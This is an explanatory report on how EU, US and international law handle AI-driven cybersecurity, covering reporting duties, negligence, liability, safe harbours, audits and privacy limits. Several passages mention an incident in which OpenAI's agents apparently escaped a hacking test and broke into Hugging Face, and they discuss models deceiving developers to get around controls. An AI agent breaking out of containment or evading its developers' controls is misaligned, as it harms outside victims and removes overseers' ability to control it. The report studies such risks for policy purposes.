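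A more basic weakness of NIS2 is that it is a directive, so each country has to write it into national law, and several missed the October 2024 deadline. *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the European Commission took Ireland, France, Spain and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to fully write it into law.

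The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of hardware and software, from baby monitors to computer programs. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability they learn attackers are exploiting. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists the deadlines. A manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

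These duties cover very few of the flaws that AI tools such as Mythos find. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that reporting a flaw is mandatory only if there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it. That seems sensible, since a central list of thousands of unrepaired flaws would be a tempting target for thieves. The Act also allows voluntary reports, but the reporting platform did not accept them when it opened, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). It also had no interface for companies' software to submit reports automatically.

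Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Article 13 (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers*, 2024) requires manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks with a view to minimising them. An annex (in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*) requires them, among other things, to test their products regularly and repair flaws without delay. Products must also have no *known* exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. On its own, that rule would give manufacturers a reason not to look for vulnerabilities, especially since AI scanners make finding them much more likely. The duty to test reduces this incentive, though a manufacturer could still choose a weak test.

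Two articles of the EU AI Act concern the security of AI systems themselves. Article 15 will require providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, for instance by protecting the system against tampering with its training data. Schuett explains that providers can show that they comply with the Act by following official European standards. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their providers must test them, including by attacking them, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

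| Provision | Who must act | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 21 | Organisations in critical sectors | Security appropriate to the risks | In force where countries have written it into national law |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Applies since September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 and Annex I | Manufacturers | Build secure products and repair flaws | Applies from December 2027 |
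| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Test and secure models, reduce systemic risks | Applies since August 2025 |

None of these provisions requires anyone to use AI. Article 55 comes closest in practice, because there can be too much material to review without it, as when Anthropic searched its transcripts for break-ins.

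By the net-harm standard, these duties should lower the harm attackers do, but they cover tool harm unevenly. Recital 86 of NIS2 warns that outside security companies have become targets, and that they pose a particular risk because they work so closely with their customers' systems. An AI agent with the same access would pose a similar risk. Article 21 requires organisations to consider the security of their direct suppliers, which should cover an agent they buy from one. But an organisation doesn't have to count the attacks its defences divert to others.

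Reporting requirements can themselves cause harm. A 24-hour deadline can take staff away from stopping the attack, so recital 102 of the NIS2 Directive says governments should prevent this. A leaked report could also reveal a flaw to hundreds of attackers when only one knew about it before. The Cyber Resilience Act therefore allows officials to delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances, and restricts information about unrepaired flaws to people who need it.

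### When leaving out a precaution is negligent

Regulators enforce the duties above, whereas negligence law usually works through lawsuits after someone is harmed. Two old American shipping cases illustrate how negligence law might apply to AI.

Following common practice is not always a defence against liability. In March 1928 a gale sank two coal barges that the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing up the east coast of the United States. Other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time. A federal appeals court held the tugs' owners liable in 1932, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

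By the same reasoning, a company that rejects a proven AI tool can't excuse itself by pointing out that its competitors reject it too. But Hand also relied on receivers being cheap and reasonably reliable, and a radio posed very little danger to the tug. The evidence for an AI agent that can change a company's network must be much stronger before failing to use it counts as careless.

Hand turned this kind of reasoning into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with its cargo while the man in charge of it was ashore. To decide whether the barge's owner should have kept him on board, Hand compared the burden of the precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

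*B* < *P* × *L*

If the precaution lowers the probability without removing it, *P* is the amount by which it falls.

Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a break-in that would cost its customers 5 million. An AI tool costing 40,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing an expected loss of 50,000 a year (1% of 5 million). That is more than the tool costs, so the company should adopt it.

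Now suppose the tool also adds a 0.3% chance of the same loss, because a thief could take it over. That expected harm of 15,000 reduces the net benefit to 35,000. The tool now costs more than it is worth, so there is no longer a duty to use it. The break-even point is an added risk of 0.2%, or one compromise in 500 years. Few sellers could prove that their tool's added risk is below that.

The tool would still be a risk-reducing use of AI, because it lowers expected harm from 100,000 to 65,000. Under the formula, the company doesn't have to buy it, because the formula includes the tool's price, which the net-harm test doesn't. Under a rule like ALARP, the company might have to buy the tool anyway, since a cost of 40,000 isn't grossly disproportionate to a benefit of 35,000.

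A court must also consider what other precautions the company has taken. Suppose two-factor authentication costs 10,000 a year and cuts the chance of a break-in from 2% to 1.1%, which averts 45,000 in expected losses. If the AI tool halved the remaining 1.1%, it would avert only another 27,500. The company could then refuse the tool even if the tool added no risk. Used this way, the formula favours the cheapest effective precautions, whether or not they use AI.

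Negligence law is a weak incentive, however. Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, which are the main result of many break-ins, and victims may never learn whose weak security exposed their data. A business would also have little chance of suing a neighbour whose better defences diverted an attacker to it.

### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, a court can presume part of the case.

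Manufacturers can also be liable for failing to provide security updates while the product is under their control. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce what they owe the victim. But only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes property and data that people use only for work. If criminals exploit a flaw in a hospital's software, an injured patient may have a claim under the directive, while the hospital would have to rely on its contract or other law.

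The directive could encourage manufacturers to use AI scanners. In most EU countries, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That will be hard to prove if a widely available scanner finds the flaw for a few hundred dollars. Volunteers who write free software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its product is not, which gives the company a reason to pay for repairs to that code.

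Sellers of protective AI face the same liability. If an agent that guards a medical device shuts the device down by mistake and a patient dies, the seller may have to pay. This makes the business best placed to reduce the harm from a tool pay for some of it. It could also discourage useful tools that mostly benefit people who didn't buy them, because the seller pays people the tool injures but can't charge everyone it protects. Public funding is a better remedy for that problem than an exemption from liability, which would also protect sellers of dangerous tools.

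Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. That rule fits a criticism by Woodward and Rogoyski, who argue that describing OpenAI's agents as having "gone rogue" at Hugging Face shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

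### Permission to look for flaws

Some protective work is legally risky because it resembles a crime. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly access a computer without authorisation, and has no public-interest defence for researchers. Someone who finds an open database of medical records and checks whether the records are really exposed could be breaking the law.

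A *safe harbour* is a legal rule that shields defined conduct from liability. Recital 60 of NIS2 encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers and to exempt them from civil liability, but doesn't require either. Portugal amended its cybercrime law in December 2025 so that researchers escape punishment if they act only to find and report vulnerabilities, do no more than necessary, and promptly report what they find. They must not seek improper profit, and the law excludes methods such as phishing and deliberately overloading a service. In the same month, Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities.

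The United States has no statutory defence for good-faith security research, but in 2022 the Justice Department made it policy not to charge people for it under the main federal computer crime law. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing or states from prosecuting under their own laws.

The American policy covers research into security flaws, and it isn't clear that getting an AI model to produce racist advice or instructions for a weapon counts as finding a security flaw. A company can also close a researcher's account without going to court. In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre therefore asked AI companies to give good-faith researchers safe harbour by promising not to sue them and protecting them against losing their accounts.

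The net-harm test strongly supports these protections, since criminals look for flaws without permission anyway. But most safe harbours were written for human researchers. If a check has a one in 10,000 chance of crashing a server, a researcher who checks 100 servers by hand will probably crash none, while an AI agent that checks a million will crash about 100, some of which may belong to hospitals.

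A safe harbour for AI agents should therefore limit the number and speed of checks, and make a person responsible for them. It also shouldn't cover accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Protecting a developer from outsiders' claims would remove a good reason for it to seal its test machines properly.

### Outside checks on developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

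The reporting duty has a high threshold. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face apparently caused neither. OpenAI might still have had to report it as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A duty to report near misses would produce far more useful information, since catastrophes should be very rare.

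Under the transparency law, developers still write their own plans. Audit laws, such as Illinois's, add an outside check. California has also adopted rules that will require yearly cybersecurity audits of many businesses that handle personal data, with the first reports due in 2028.

An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor checks. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would have passed if an auditor had checked only whether it had an alarm and a person to answer it. The auditor would have learned more by setting off a false alarm and measuring how long staff took to stop the test.

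Woodward and Rogoyski similarly complain that regulation concentrates on the terms on which companies release models to the public and pays too little attention to how people deploy them. In the Hugging Face case, the failure happened inside the company before any release. They add that any organisation can practise containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model, so auditors don't need a frontier model to check that containment.

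Federal policy relies on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord may still reduce risk, because a company that publicly breaks a promise to the president has something to lose. But its effect should be measured against what the signatories would have done anyway, and two of them had already promised to let in outside evaluators. The companies most likely to cut corners also don't have to sign. Binding audits avoid that problem, but they cost money and can give false reassurance. Both the accord and audits should be judged by whether they lead developers to change something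 dangerous.

### Limits on watching people and hitting back

Many protective tools monitor what people do. The NIS2 recital that encourages the use of AI also requires that use to comply with data protection law, including the principle that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. European law accepts network security as a legitimate reason for processing personal data if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. An employer can probably use AI to flag a login from an unusual country, but it would be much harder to justify using AI to read every private message employees send in case one contains signs of a security threat.

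Governments are subject to stricter limits. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a French surveillance law in a case brought by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net. The court held that a government may run automated analysis on everybody's traffic and location data, such as who contacted whom and from where, only while the country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A court or an independent body must also be able to review the decision to use such analysis.

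The AI Act similarly bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Under recital 98 of NIS2, end-to-end encryption should not be weakened, which rules out some of the easiest ways to have AI scan private messages.

These limits are worth having even though they may occasionally prevent a use of AI that would have saved lives, because calculating net harm doesn't protect privacy by itself. Under the court's approach, a government must identify a real threat, and the permission ends when the threat ends.

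European policy also discourages retaliation. Under recital 57 of NIS2, governments should promote "active cyber protection", which includes detecting and blocking attacks quickly but excludes offensive measures. If a company's AI agent traces stolen files to a server and breaks in to delete them, it may damage a second victim, because attackers often work through computers they have taken over. The server could belong to a dental practice that does not know it is involved. A human team could make the same mistake, but an agent could repeat it hundreds of times before anyone noticed.

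### Harm that crosses borders

States also owe each other *due diligence*, meaning reasonable care to prevent activities in their territory from harming other countries. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) applies two principles of international law to AI.

Under the Corfu Channel case, a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters badly damaged two British warships and killed dozens of sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. Coco and Dias argue that "knowingly" includes what a state should have known. AI's potential to fail in situations for which it was not trained is well documented, so a state that allows its use in such situations can't easily claim to be surprised by a failure.

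The other is the *no-harm principle*, which covers significant cross-border harm even if the activity that caused it was lawful. Its standard of care rises with the size of the possible harm, so a small chance of disaster is enough to trigger the principle. States also have to keep up with technological and scientific developments. Coco and Dias give the example of one country's tests of AI-powered robots causing significant harm in another. A hacking test that escaped containment would be a close parallel. Since the events of July 2026, a government that hosts such tests can hardly claim that an escape was unforeseeable.

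Both principles require a state only to act reasonably within its means, although it must acquire at least a minimum ability to do so. Coco and Dias propose measures that include impact assessments, testing, continued oversight and regulation. They also discuss the law of armed conflict, which adds further duties.

Due diligence covers harm to foreigners, which domestic regulators can easily overlook. But a state breaches either principle only after harm has occurred, and some lawyers doubt that the no-harm principle extends beyond the environment. Both principles also concern harm that comes from a state's territory, so they offer little to countries that depend on somebody else's protective AI. For example, an ally that suddenly lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 would probably have had no claim under either principle.

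### Should the law name the tool?

The EU laws discussed above mostly set a level of security and let organisations choose how to reach it. The main reason to do this is that tools go out of date faster than laws. For years, many security rules required people to change their passwords every few months. In 2017 the American standards agency NIST advised against this, partly because people respond by choosing weaker passwords, but many organisations kept doing it to satisfy auditors. A 2024 law requiring banks to use a particular deepfake detector would probably be out of date by now.

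If a law requires organisations to install a particular AI tool, a flaw in that tool would expose all of them to attack. They would also have to buy the tool even if they could use an alternative, such as taking old records offline.

But a rule can keep an old tool in use even without naming it. Help Net Security's *NIS2* (2024) describes the concern that companies will stay with widely accepted older technology because they fear penalties, even if newer AI systems detect threats more precisely. A manager who buys what everyone else buys has an easy defence after a break-in. The *T.J. Hooper* ruling weakens that defence in American courts. Regulators could weaken it further by publishing a performance test and promising to accept any tool that passes.

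A harder problem is that an organisation's record of break-ins is weak evidence of how secure it is. In the negligence example, the company without the AI tool has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a break-in, and the company with it has about a 90% chance, so a regulator who waits for break-ins can't tell them apart. It is better to measure things that happen often, such as how many days a company takes to install an urgent patch, or how many simulated attacks its staff detect. Similarly, the new American policy on DNA screening has NIST test suppliers' software by trying to deceive it.

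Letting each organisation choose its own security measures works badly for those that lack the expertise to choose well. NIS2 excludes most companies with fewer than 50 employees, though its recital 56 acknowledges that small companies often lack money and awareness, and that criminals increasingly attack them to reach their customers. A small clinic may not know what level of security is "appropriate", and fining it would not provide the expertise it needs.

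For such organisations, a specific requirement can be better than a general one if the measure is cheap, well tested and unlikely to do harm. Two-factor authentication meets those conditions. Most AI security tools don't yet, because few have been independently tested and some need deep access to the network. Governments could instead offer the better ones for free, as recital 57 already suggests for detection tools and security checks. That would help weak organisations without forcing anyone to keep a tool after it stops working.

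The Cyber Resilience Act takes a more promising approach by putting the duty on manufacturers. From December 2027 their products must, where applicable, install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. A manufacturer can then use AI to find a flaw and send the fix to thousands of clinics, which don't have to buy or understand the AI. But Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* points out that this part of the Act will cover products already on the market only if somebody substantially modifies them. Clinics often keep equipment for a decade or more, so manufacturers won't have to provide automatic updates for many of the machines that most need them.
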